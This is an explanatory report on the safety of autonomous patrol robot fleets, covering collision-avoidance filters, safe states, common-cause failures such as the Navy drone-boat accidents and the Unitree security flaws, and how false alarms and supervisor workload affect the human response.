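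Having no collisions in 1,800 episodes is consistent with a true rate as high as about one in 600, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a fleet that ran ten comparable episodes a day would have a collision about every two months. Gadipudi and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of collision, but it applies only if their training examples cover the situations the robots meet in use. Removing the filter also means that nothing can correct a bad command before the robot carries it out.

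Their work also shows a problem with training a controller behind a filter. The filter blocks dangerous commands, so the controller gets no data on their consequences and can learn to overvalue them. It also encounters few near-collisions, so it gets little training in recovering from them. A controller trained this way may work well until the filter fails. Developers should therefore test it in simulation with the filter off, and count how often the filter intervenes when it is on.

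Learning can reduce collisions without a separate filter. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained racing drones against one another. The drones beat a champion-level human pilot at speeds above 22 metres per second and had half the collision rate of drones trained alone. Geles and colleagues conclude that practice with others improves safety more than isolated constraints do. Their result supports adding such practice, but the remaining collision rate is still far too high for a machine that flies over people.

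Filters also appeared to help in tests with a single real robot. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a delivery robot completed all ten obstacle courses with either of two learned filters, compared with seven for the best planner without a filter. The filters were trained only on synthetic warehouse data, so the result is encouraging evidence that they can transfer to a real robot. But chance alone would produce a gap of three or more runs about one time in five, and none of the obstacles moved.

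### Where the guarantees fail

**Sensing errors.** A filter can only keep a robot away from obstacles that the robot's sensors detect. In March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot drove through the glass wall of a Chicago bus shelter. The company said that all three of the robot's sensor systems had missed the glass, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI accident reports. Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* reported that a Coco Robotics robot broke the glass of a second shelter two days later. Nobody was hurt. Using several sensors adds less protection if they all miss the same material. Tests should include glass, thin table legs and child-sized dummies under the lighting and weather at the site.

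Small measurement errors also matter. In the delivery-platform tests, the barrier value sometimes fell slightly below zero, perhaps because of sensor noise or an inaccurate model of the robot. The mathematical guarantee did not apply while the value was negative, but a physical margin added around each obstacle kept the robot from hitting anything.

Engineers must add the distance covered during the longest data delay to the required separation. If two robots approach each other, each moving at 1.3 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 1.3 metres in half a second. A robot relying on positions that are half a second old overestimates the gap by that amount. Running the filter faster does not correct old data. In *ORN-CBF* (2025), an earlier paper on one of the learned filters, the ground robot's filter ran 200 times a second, while the obstacle map for a small drone updated only ten times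 a second. A drone moving at 5 metres per second travels half a metre between such updates.

Each neighbour adds another limit on what a robot may do, and these limits can conflict, leaving no permissible command. If vehicles approach a robot from both ends of a narrow aisle, backing away from one takes it towards the other, and standing still leaves it between them. It could avoid either vehicle alone, but not both unless they stop. Researchers call such situations leaky corners, and finding all of them in advance remains an unsolved problem, according to Choi and colleagues. Conventional aircraft collision-avoidance systems rely on earlier traffic planning to keep more than two aircraft from meeting at once.

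The software must choose a command even when none satisfies every limit. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), the filter never exceeds the physical limits of the motors but may relax its learned safety limits. This is reasonable, since a robot cannot brake harder than its brakes allow, but the safety guarantee then lapses in the most difficult situations. The paper leaves tyre friction, deadlock and transfer to real hardware as open problems. Fleet operators should log each time the filter relaxes a safety limit and treat it as a near miss.

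The two robots in the head-on example slow down as they approach and stop one metre apart. Neither steps aside, because moving sideways would change the desired command more than braking does. They avoid a collision but stay there indefinitely, a situation called deadlock.

Fixed obstacles can trap a robot in the same way. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) describes a simulated area with five oval obstacles where a robot with a safety filter could get stuck permanently at any of three wrong places. Training the controller together with the filter removed these traps. In an existing fleet, a rule that robots pass on the right would free two robots blocking each other in a wide aisle. A timer could also call the supervisor if either robot stays still too long, because a deadlock leaves a gap in the patrol even though it causes no collision.

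A filter for a team of robots can assume that each robot will do its share of the avoiding, but it can't assume that of a child. If a child runs at the example robot at 2 metres per second, the filter's mathematical condition requires the robot to reverse at 0.67 metres per second when he is 3 metres away and at 1.25 when he is 2 metres away. But the Arizona robot knocked someone down by reversing, so a robot that backs away from one person needs to detect people behind it as reliably as those in front. Braking is usually safer, even when it violates the condition.

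People may also attack the robot. Police in Mountain View, California, arrested a man in April 2017 for allegedly hitting and knocking over a K5 (Reisinger, 2017). No limit on the robot's own commands can prevent this, so designers have to consider where a 300-pound machine will fall and whether its wheels will keep turning once it is on its side.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is usually safe for a wheeled robot, as long as its brakes hold and it is not blocking an exit or standing in a road. After the collision in Tallinn, the robot stayed at the scene for about ten minutes before contacting its support team to get it off the roadway, according to Starship. During that time, it was an obstacle to traffic. An outdoor robot should therefore still be able to reach the nearest kerb after most faults.

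A legged robot uses its motors to stay upright, so if an emergency stop cuts their power, it may collapse onto a person beside it or fall down a staircase. Its safe state is sitting or lying on level ground, and reaching that state takes a few seconds and needs working legs and balance sensors. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) describes two incidents at public demonstrations, in which one humanoid collided with and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu and another fell on a stage in Shenzhen. Standards for legged robots have to account for the fact that a stopped robot may not be stable.

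Collision filters for legged robots depend on the robot keeping its balance. *Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a two-stage filter on several real legged robots. One stage plans a safe path ahead, and the other corrects the speed command at each moment. The filter's safety guarantee assumes that the robot accurately follows the corrected command. A robot slipping on wet steps does not, so it can slide towards someone even when the command is safe.

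A drone that switches off its motors at 30 metres hits the ground about 2.5 seconds later at 24 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. If it was flying forward at 10 metres per second, it lands about 25 metres ahead of the point where the motors stopped. Its safe state is therefore on the ground in a place without people, so it must plan a route with suitable landing places along it and keep enough charge to reach one.

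A boat with its engine off drifts 600 metres in ten minutes in a current of one metre per second. Other vessels can strike it, as happened to a stalled drone boat in a US Navy test in 2025. An anchor helps in shallow water outside busy channels. Elsewhere, the boat needs lights and radio signals to warn other crews, and enough power to hold its position or move clear.

| Robot | If it simply stops | Safer state | What must still work |
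|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled | Stands still, possibly in the way | Parked with brakes on, clear of exits and traffic | Brakes, steering and some drive power |
| Legged | Can fall if its motors lose power | Sitting or lying on level ground | Leg motors and balance sensors |
| Flying | Falls, or hovers until its battery runs low | Landed away from people | Motors, navigation and reserve charge |
| Floating | Drifts | Anchored or holding position away from traffic | Anchor or engine, lights and radio |

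The Simplex monitor has to switch to the backup while the robot can still reach its safe state. Reaching that state may take a second for a wheeled robot and several minutes for a drone far from a landing place. Developers should trigger faults at the worst moments, such as when the robot is halfway down a staircase, above a busy car park or in the middle of a channel, and they should do this in simulation or at an empty test site before trying it near people. They should also disable the part that the safe state depends on, because a drone that lands safely after losing its radio link may have no safe response to losing a motor.

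## Faults that spread through a fleet

Braking filters and safe states limit the harm when one robot fails, and the rest of the fleet can then cover its ground. The ring of twelve posts needs five robots to keep the gaps short enough when one breaks down. That calculation assumes the other four keep working. In a common-cause failure, one fault or event disables several robots, or several safeguards, at once. Identical robots are especially prone to this because they share software, parts, maps, radio links and often a charging station.

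### Why identical robots are not independent safeguards

Suppose two robots guard the same gate. Each has a dangerous failure, one that could hurt somebody or leave the gate unwatched, about once in 10,000 hours, which is a rate of 0.0001 an hour. If the robots fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001,

or 1 in 100 million. A pair running day and night would have such an hour about once in 11,000 years.

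Nuclear engineers developed the beta-factor model in the 1970s because backup equipment does not fail independently. The model assumes that a share β of each unit's failures strikes all the units together, while the rest strike one unit at a time. If λ is the failure rate of one robot, the probability that two robots fail in the same hour is approximately

P = βλ + ((1 − β)λ)².

With λ = 0.0001 and β = 5 per cent, the first term is 5 in a million and the second is about 9 in a billion. The joint rate is therefore about 500 times the rate for independent robots, and both robots fail together about once every 23 years.

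Adding more robots barely changes this result, because the first term does not depend on how many there are.

| Robots guarding the gate | Chance that all fail in a given hour, β = 0 | β = 1% | β = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 200,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 1 in 200,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 trillion | 1 in a million | 1 in 200,000 |

Both robots can also be out of action together if the second fails while the first is waiting for repair. If that wait is 24 hours, independent failures leave the gate without either robot about 0.5 times per million hours. That is much more often than both fail in the same hour, which happens once per 100 million hours, but common causes still produce ten times as many joint failures.

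Operators can rarely measure β. Suppose an operator has recorded 40 dangerous failures, 2 of which disabled the whole fleet. The best estimate of β is 5 per cent, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 to about 17 per cent. If each robot has one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours, a fleet of ten would take more than four years to produce even 40 failures. Engineers therefore usually estimate β from checklists that cover factors such as whether the units share a power supply or a maintenance crew.

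A value of 5 per cent may suit worn motors and loose connectors, but it is far too low for faults in shared software. If a program crashes on a certain date, every robot running it crashes on that date. Copies of a learned controller also share its weaknesses. If one robot fails to recognise a person lying on the ground, a second robot with the same trained detector will probably fail too, so sending it to check adds little.

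### The Navy's drone-boat accidents

The beta-factor model covers events that affect all the robots at once, but a fault in a single robot can also endanger the others. In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software problem, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted by Dawn as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025).

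The boats came from rival makers, so the collision did not involve two identical machines with the same defect. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat from the footage as a Saronic Corsair and the other as a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), made by BlackSea Technologies. A GARC can travel at 22 knots, covering about 110 metres in ten seconds. At that speed, it needs either a prompt warning that a boat ahead has stalled or sensors that detect the boat without one.

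A few weeks earlier, on 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. Reuters identified the vessel as another BlackSea boat, but the Navy would not confirm the model to DefenseScoop (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

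An unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter told Reuters that software failures and human error combined to cause both accidents. The person also described breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. In such a breakdown, two programs fail to exchange information correctly, which can happen even when the radio link works.

The published evidence on the collision includes a software fault that stopped the first boat, but it does not explain why the second boat failed to avoid it or what mistake a person made. For the capsizing, the Navy's preliminary investigation found that the vessel received an "inadvertent command" to start its engine. The Maritime Executive states that a person sent the command, but the Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether the cause was human or technical. Human error is therefore plausible in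 the capsizing but officially unconfirmed.

The Navy does not appear to have published final findings on either accident. *Incident 1561* (2026), the AI Incident Database's record of the capsizing, was created a year afterwards and still cites only DefenseScoop's original report. After the capsizing, the Navy paused the exercise for a safety review and promised additional procedures without describing them. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later suspended a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris defended its product's safety, and the suspension does not prove that its software caused either accident.

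Both types of boat remain in use. In July 2026, the Navy confirmed the GARC's first live-fire exercise, a little over two weeks after three Corsairs took part in a strike on an Iranian naval base, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). Operators can control GARCs individually or as a swarm. The continued use of both boats shows that the Navy still has confidence in them, but not whether anyone fixed the faults of 2025.

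### One link for every robot

Another Navy test that summer fit the beta-factor model more closely. In August 2025, a worldwide outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, left two dozen uncrewed boats bobbing off California and halted operations for almost an hour. Navy officials realised they had hit a single point of failure, according to Jeans (2026) in *Exclusive-Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*.

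This was one of several test disruptions linked to Starlink, according to internal Navy documents that Reuters reviewed for the same report (Marine Link, 2026). In April 2025, the network had struggled to serve boats and airborne drones together because they needed so much bandwidth. In its report on those tests, quoted by TechRadar, the Navy concluded that reliance on Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". The Navy also had problems with radios and with a Viasat network system during the tests.

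A trial with a few robots can easily miss faults that appear only when more robots share a network link. Suppose a link carries 20 megabits per second and each robot's video needs 3. The link can handle six robots, but a seventh raises demand to 21 and can degrade the link for all of them. If robots send video only when they detect something, the fleet may work well for months and then overload the link during its first serious incident. Stop commands and position reports need little bandwidth, so the network should always send them before video.

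The August outage was also harsher than the random message losses in the simulated tests of learned patrol teams, because it cut off all the boats at the same time.

### Driverless taxis and delivery drones

Two accidents in commercial fleets show other ways many robots can fail together. One fleet carried passengers and the other delivered parcels, so their failure rates are weak evidence about patrol robots, but both ran many similar vehicles on the same software.

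On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars asked during the power cut that some waited too long for an answer. Waymo also said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals that day. A test of one car at one dark junction would therefore probably have missed the problem, because the delay appeared only when many cars needed help at once.

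On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones struck the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one after the other, and federal authorities opened an investigation. A crane missing from one drone's map is missing from every copy of that map, and if one drone's sensors miss a thin cable, the next drone's can miss it too. A second drone on the same route therefore offers no protection against such an error.

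When a robot crashes or loses contact without explanation, fleet software can reduce the risk of a repeat by closing the area around the robot's last known position to the others until a person has checked it. Operators of a patrol fleet also have to consider that an intruder may have disabled the robot. They can view the area through a fixed camera, or send a different type of robot that keeps its distance, without repeating the first robot's approach.

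### Flaws in Unitree robots

An attacker can deliberately cause a common-cause failure and choose when it happens. Security researchers have paid the most attention to Unitree's robots, partly because they are cheap and easy to buy. In 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that the company had installed an undisclosed remote-access service on the Go1, an older robot dog. Anyone who found the service's public web interface could locate the robots and watch live video from those online, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*. They could also take full control of any robot whose owner had not changed the default password.

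The two researchers identified 1,900 connected robots, according to a letter from the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025). The researchers could not tell whether Unitree had created the access deliberately or through careless design. Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained a management key for a third-party service, that it had since shut the service down, and that the flaw did not affect newer models.

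In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a different flaw in those newer models, the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the flaw let someone within Bluetooth range take complete control of a robot, which could then search for and take over other Unitree robots nearby without further human help. The robots shared an encryption key built into their software. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) points out that access to one robot might therefore expose the setup messages of others. The shared key is a common cause of failure, since changing the password on one robot does not protect the rest.

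Makris and Finisterre had first contacted Unitree in May and published their findings after the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Makris warned that an attacker could also stop a robot from installing new software, so a robot taken over before the fixes were released might never receive them.

In August 2026, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed two further flaws in the G1. One gave an attacker access over Bluetooth to the computer that controls the robot's walking, according to SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot*. Laflamme showed that one G1 could pass the attack to another, but he tested this on only two robots in the same room. In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Paganini (2026) concludes that it remains unclear how far such an attack could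 spread.

The consequences Laflamme listed included spying through the cameras and microphones, changing the movement software, and disabling collision detection on a machine weighing about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). Disabling collision detection would defeat a safety filter that runs on the same computer, even if the filter's mathematics were sound.

Unitree responded better this time. By early August, before Laflamme published his findings, it had added a check to its cloud service that blocked part of the attack. On 1 September it released new robot software that reportedly stops the rest, though Laflamme had not verified the fix, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

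### Who used the affected robots

Nottinghamshire Police in England had begun testing a Go2 for armed incidents, rather than regular patrols, when the Bluetooth flaw became public. Makris said he and Finisterre had tried to warn the force beforehand but received no reply. The force's firearms training team planned to spend three months assessing whether the robot could enter dangerous situations in place of officers, according to BBC's *Police test robot dog for potential UK rollout*.

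Police in the US cities of Pullman, Port St. Lucie and Topeka have also bought Unitree dogs, according to The Wire China. Topeka bought three, paying $5,360 for the first, and sends them ahead of officers when, for example, a suspect has barricaded himself indoors. A police spokesman said the department could not afford better robots from other companies. The article does not name the models, so it does not show which of the flaws, if any, affected these robots.

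The closest case to a patrol fleet is in Shanghai, where a development in Baoshan District began testing six robot dogs alongside drones on 28 September 2025, eight days after the Bluetooth flaw was disclosed. The machines watch streets, parks and construction sites and report to one control system, according to City News Service's *Shanghai deploys robot dogs, drones for city patrols* (2025). A photo caption identifies the dogs as Unitree robots but does not give the model.

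Taipei said its contractor would need government approval and outside cybersecurity certification before using a Chinese-made robot dog for planned sidewalk patrols, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taipei says China-made robot dog not yet approved for use* (2025). Days later, before the patrols had started, a national agency blocked the project over security concerns about Chinese components, TVBS News reported in *Taipei robotic dogs face security review over China ties* (2025). Certification would be a useful safeguard for a robot from any country, because a domestic maker can also give every unit the same key.

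These reports show what an attacker could do, but they do not document an attack that spread through a working fleet or an injury caused by a hacked patrol robot. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred, because owners may not notice a quiet intrusion. It also makes the risk harder to estimate, since a demonstration with two robots does not measure how quickly an attack would spread through a depot or how often anyone would try one.

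A patrol's layout would affect how a fault spreads. On the ring of twelve posts, three robots moving at 1.3 metres per second stay about 310 metres apart, usually too far for Bluetooth, but they come within range when they return to a shared charging station. If each robot instead patrols its own stretch, neighbours can also meet at the boundaries.

The problem extends beyond one maker. Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a robot dog from Ghost Robotics. Its controller app has three serious flaws, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s account of a Spanish government advisory. One lets anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it or trigger its emergency stop without logging in. Another lets an attacker on the local network cut off the operator and keep them from regaining control. The advisory reported no fix.

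A database launched in December 2026 by the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, listed 255 flaws specific to robots. An attacker could exploit 167 of them over a network with no login and no action by the user. Only 127 had confirmed evidence of a fix. The group judged that 81 could have serious physical effects, but stressed that these were its own assessments, not proven attacks. The database counts disclosed flaws, so it cannot show how many robots have been compromised.

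### Requirements for the whole fleet

Each robot needs a fixed limit on what it may do when it stops receiving messages. A wheeled robot at a fenced depot might slow down after 5 seconds without a valid message, switch to a fixed section of the site after a minute, and park clear of exits after half an hour. Drones need separate landing places or staggered landing times because they could collide if they all returned to one dock at once.

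Commands should carry an expiry time, so that a robot does not act on a ten-minute-old instruction when the connection returns. Some commands also need a physical barrier. For example, if a crew disconnects a drone boat's engine before towing it, an accidental start command from a person or a program cannot start the engine. Operators should test the limits by cutting the shared link to the entire fleet while the robots are on patrol at a closed site.

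An operator should install new software on a few robots before the rest, and keep the old version ready to restore. Suppose an update contains a fault that stops a robot once in 100 hours on average. One robot running the update for a day has a 21 per cent chance of revealing the fault, while three robots running it for a week have a 99 per cent chance. If the fault appears only once in 10,000 hours, the same three robots have only about a 5 per cent chance of revealing it in a week. Staging therefore catches frequent faults but is likely to miss rare ones, so it cannot replace testing before release.

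Security fixes complicate this rule, since every robot that waits for an update remains open to attack. The operator can shorten the stages and keep the waiting robots off shared networks, or take them out of service if the flaw is serious. Each robot should accept only updates signed by the maker, and the operator should check afterwards which version each robot is running.

Robots should have their own network, separate from the one used by the site's visitors and office computers, and each robot should have its own keys. Dividing a large fleet into groups limits how far an intruder can get from one robot. Security researcher Víctor Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that users of Unitree's robots should connect them only to isolated Wi-Fi and turn Bluetooth off. Both measures matter because isolated Wi-Fi does not block an attack that passes directly between two robots at a charging station.

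The stop command should work even if the main computer has crashed or an attacker controls it. On a wheeled robot, a separate receiver can cut power to the motors and apply the brakes. A legged robot needs a small backup controller that can make it sit, and a drone needs one that can land it. Testers should freeze the main software while the robot is moving and then press the stop button.

Thieves also have a reason to target a fleet-wide stop button, because pressing it halts every patrol at once. The receiver should therefore verify who sent the command, and the site needs guards or fixed cameras that can take over while the robots are stopped.

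Unlike a second identical robot, a different kind of backup, such as a fixed camera, can lower β, the share of failures that the robot and its backup have in common. If the robot and camera share 0.5 per cent of their failures instead of 5 per cent, and each fails at the rate in the earlier example, the chance of losing both in a given hour falls from about 5 in a million to 0.5 in a million. Mixed equipment takes more work, because each product needs its own maintenance and security fixes, and robots from different makers must still be able to avoid each other.

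Engineers should check which power, network, maps and software each backup relies on before counting it as independent. A camera on the same circuit as the charging station will fail in the same power cut, and two different makes of boat that depend on one satellite service will both lose contact when that service fails.

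## Alarms and the people who supervise the robots

Patrol robots, and the fixed cameras that take over when a robot fails, protect a site only if somebody acts on what they record. Most of the robots cannot detain an intruder or treat an injury, so they raise an alarm, and people elsewhere decide whether to send a guard or call the police.

### From sensor to response

At Citizens Bank's campus in Rhode Island, an Asylon robot dog and a drone take turns on patrol for about 16 hours a day. According to Security Management's *Prioritizing Patrols*, an alarm there passes through these stages:

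1. A camera or thermal sensor picks up a shape, a movement or a source of heat.
2. Software classifies it, for example as an open door, a person who seems to be hiding, or a parked car with its engine running.
3. The robot sends an alert to an analyst in Asylon's remote operations centre.
4. The analyst calls the bank's own control room.
5. The bank's security staff decide whether to send an officer or call the police.

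An emergency goes unanswered if any of these stages fails. A wrongful arrest or an armed response to a false alarm takes at least two failures, because the software has to be wrong and the people reviewing its alarms have to miss the mistake. Each extra person in the chain therefore gives some protection against false alarms, but also adds delay and another chance for a real alarm to get lost.

### The button in Huntington Park

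In June 2019, the police in Huntington Park, a small city near Los Angeles, began using a Knightscope K5 in Salt Lake Park. The robot had an emergency button and the word "POLICE" on its body. When a fight broke out in the car park a few months later, a visitor named Cogo Guebara ran to the robot and pressed the button repeatedly. The only reply was "step out of the way", according to NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019). She crouched in front of the camera in case it needed to see her face, but that did not help either.

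Her companion, Rudy Espericuta, called 911. About 15 minutes later, after the fight had ended, an ambulance took away a woman with a bleeding cut on her head. The robot had continued along its route, pausing occasionally to play a message asking visitors to keep the park clean.

Cosme Lozano, the police chief, told NBC News that the button's calls went to Knightscope instead of the police, and that only Knightscope could watch the robot's live video. NBC News did not report whether anyone at the company received Guebara's call. The AI Incident Database lists the case as a robot that failed to respond, but the more important failure was that people had set up the button to call the wrong place.

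Lozano said the department was not advertising the button because it was still working out its procedures. The park had no signs about the robot. But a visitor who sees an emergency button on a machine marked "POLICE" will reasonably expect it to reach the police. A button that doesn't do so is worse than no button, because people lose time on it before they call for help by phone.

At the time, Lozano said that calls would go straight to the police dispatch centre once the robot was fully connected. In February 2020, Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020) claimed that visitors could now use the button to reach the dispatchers immediately. The order form in the City of Huntington Park's *Revised Knightscope Agreement* (2020), from March 2020, lists one K5, five licences for Knightscope's monitoring console and a discounted price of $72,000 a year, but does not specify where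 the button's calls go. The city council voted 5–0 in July 2021 to keep the robot for two more years, and Knightscope announced another renewal in 2024. The renewals suggest that the city was satisfied, but only a test call from the robot to a dispatcher would show that the button works.

Knightscope also published a police comparison of the park from June to December 2018, before the robot arrived, with the same months of 2019. Crime and incident reports fell from 48 to 26, and all recorded police activity fell from 277 entries to 249. The police concluded that the robot was having a positive effect and described it as "operating at full capacity" in the second period. But Lozano had told NBC News during that period that neither the button nor the video reached his officers. Some of the drop could come from calls for help that went to Knightscope and never entered police records. Building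 work had also closed part of the robot's route, and the police did not compare the park with a similar one that had no robot.

### When an alarm identifies the wrong person

In October 2025, software that searches security video for guns raised an alarm about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been holding an empty crisp packet. Armed police made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. The school system's security staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know that and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support.

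Human review worked in this case, but the cancellation did not reach everyone who had received the alarm. The camera was fixed to a building, but a patrol robot that sends alerts to both a remote centre and a local control room could cause the same confusion.

A correct reading can also lead to the wrong person. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held a family with children at gunpoint after a number-plate reader linked their car to a stolen motorcycle from another state with the same plate number. Anyone who compared the vehicle type as well as the number would have caught the error.

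Knightscope advertised a licence plate reader on the K5 that can scan 1,200 plates a minute, according to NBC News. At that speed, a reader that was right 99.9 per cent of the time would still misread more than one plate a minute. Most misread numbers match nothing on a police list and cause no alarm, but the few that do match cause false alarms that look exactly like real ones.

The wording of an alarm affects how dangerous an error is. Officers who hear "man with a gun" will probably arrive with their weapons drawn. An alarm worded "Camera software reports a possible gun; nobody has confirmed it" gives them a reason to look first.

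### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 in 10,000 people a robot sees is an intruder, and its detector is right 99 per cent of the time about both intruders and everyone else. Among a million people there are 100 intruders, and the detector raises an alarm for 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms, 1 per cent of the other 999,900 people. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100.

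In general, if b is the share of people who are intruders, s the chance of an alarm for an intruder and f the chance of one for anybody else, then

share of alarms that are real = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)).

The result depends heavily on b, so the same detector can be excellent at one site and almost useless at another.

| Intruders among the people seen | Example of such a place | Share of alarms that are real |
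|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Fenced depot at night | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | Depot with a night shift | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Office campus after hours | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Shopping centre by day | 1% |

These sites are only illustrative, but they show why a manufacturer's accuracy figure means little without knowing where it was measured. For half the alarms in the shopping centre to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only 1 in 10,000 ordinary people.

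A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If an analyst reviews every alarm and is also right 99 per cent of the time, about half of the alarms that pass both checks are real, and the two checks together still catch 98 per cent of intruders. The second check adds much less if the analyst sees only the same dark, blurred image that the software misread. Checking another camera or the list of staff on duty helps more than reviewing the same image again.

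Makers should also state whether an error rate applies to each person or to each video frame. If software checks ten frames a second and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, a robot filming an empty car park raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

Measured false alarm rates for patrol robots are harder to find than claims about what the robots have caught. Laird and colleagues reported that the MDARS robot's sensors at Anniston had to detect intruders up to 10 metres away and reliably detected them up to 30. They described the false alarms from worn brushes but did not say how many there were in total over the eight months. Asylon's co-founder told Security Management that the company had reported and responded to more than 6,000 security incidents. That figure cannot show how accurate its robots are without a count of false alarms.

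Burglar alarms are a rough comparison. According to a guide for police published by the US Justice Department, between 94 and 98 per cent of burglar-alarm calls are false. Many of those come from owners who enter the wrong code or leave a window open, so a robot with a camera and a human analyst should produce fewer false alarms. Still, the figure shows that people will tolerate many false alarms from a security product, and police forces have learned to treat such calls as a low priority. A supervisor who has dismissed a long run of false alarms may also dismiss a real one.

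### How many robots one person can supervise

False alarms also use up the supervisor's time. A robot that passes 300 people an hour with the detector described above raises about three false alarms an hour, or one every 20 minutes. If each takes two minutes to check, a common estimate called fan-out gives the number of robots that one person can handle:

fan-out = (time a robot runs unaided ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1.

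If each robot runs unaided for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one supervisor can handle 20/2 + 1 = 11 robots. While the first robot runs unaided, the supervisor spends two minutes on each of the other ten, then returns to the first just as it needs help again.

This works only if the calls arrive exactly two minutes apart, and even then the supervisor never has a spare moment. Real calls come at irregular times. The table shows what happens if the robots call at random, with the same averages of 20 and 2 minutes.

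| Robots per supervisor | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Share of calls that must wait | Average wait over all calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 18% | 24 seconds |
| 6 | 52% | 44% | 1.3 minutes |
| 11 | 84% | 79% | 4.3 minutes |

On the ring of guard posts, an intruder needs five minutes to get through a lock. With eleven robots, an alarm would wait, on average, for most of that time before anyone looked at it.

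The estimate does not hold when one event affects the whole fleet, as when a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo's cars waiting for remote staff. If fog confuses all eleven robots at once, the supervisor reaches the last one after 20 minutes. An intruder who started at the same moment would finish before the supervisor got to the fourth robot.

The formula also leaves out the time a person needs to understand a scene after looking at a different one. If that adds a minute to each intervention, the fan-out falls from 11 to 7. The formula counts only robots that call for help, so a robot with a problem its software doesn't recognise adds nothing to the supervisor's calculated workload, even though it may need help the most.

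*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) notes that the number of robots a person can supervise varies so widely with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour that no universal limit makes sense.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The highest number of robots supervised by one person in a field test comes from OFFSET, DARPA's programme of urban combat exercises. In November 2021, one of its teams tested whether a single "swarm commander" could direct ground robots and drones together at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

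The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the site as a three-dimensional model. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan in phases. During the mission, the commander started each phase and gave extra orders such as "surveil this building", but did not drive the vehicles. Software chose suitable vehicles nearby and planned their routes, and charged drones could replace those with low batteries. In an account by Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

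The researchers estimated the commander's workload from wearable sensors that recorded heart rate, posture and other signals, including speech and background noise. Neural networks turned these into a score every few seconds, and the researchers added a value for visual effort from a model of the task. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2 per cent reached that level. At one estimate every five seconds, this is about half an hour of overload in 17 hours. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, the commanders crossed the threshold often, but only for a few minutes at a time, and they still completed their missions.

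This is good evidence that one person can direct a large group when the job is choosing among prepared plans, but it is weaker evidence about security guards. Only two commanders took part, and both had helped build the system and used it for three to eight hours a week. The neural networks had been trained on a different task, a simulation of supervising a remote aircraft. The visual part of the score was not based on a measurement, although a person watching a hundred robots relies mostly on sight.

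The exercise also used printed tags to represent hostile people, bystanders and explosives, and a vehicle that read a tag could look up what it represented. The commander therefore did not have to do the hardest part of a patrol supervisor's work, which is deciding from a poor image whether somebody is a burglar or a cleaner.

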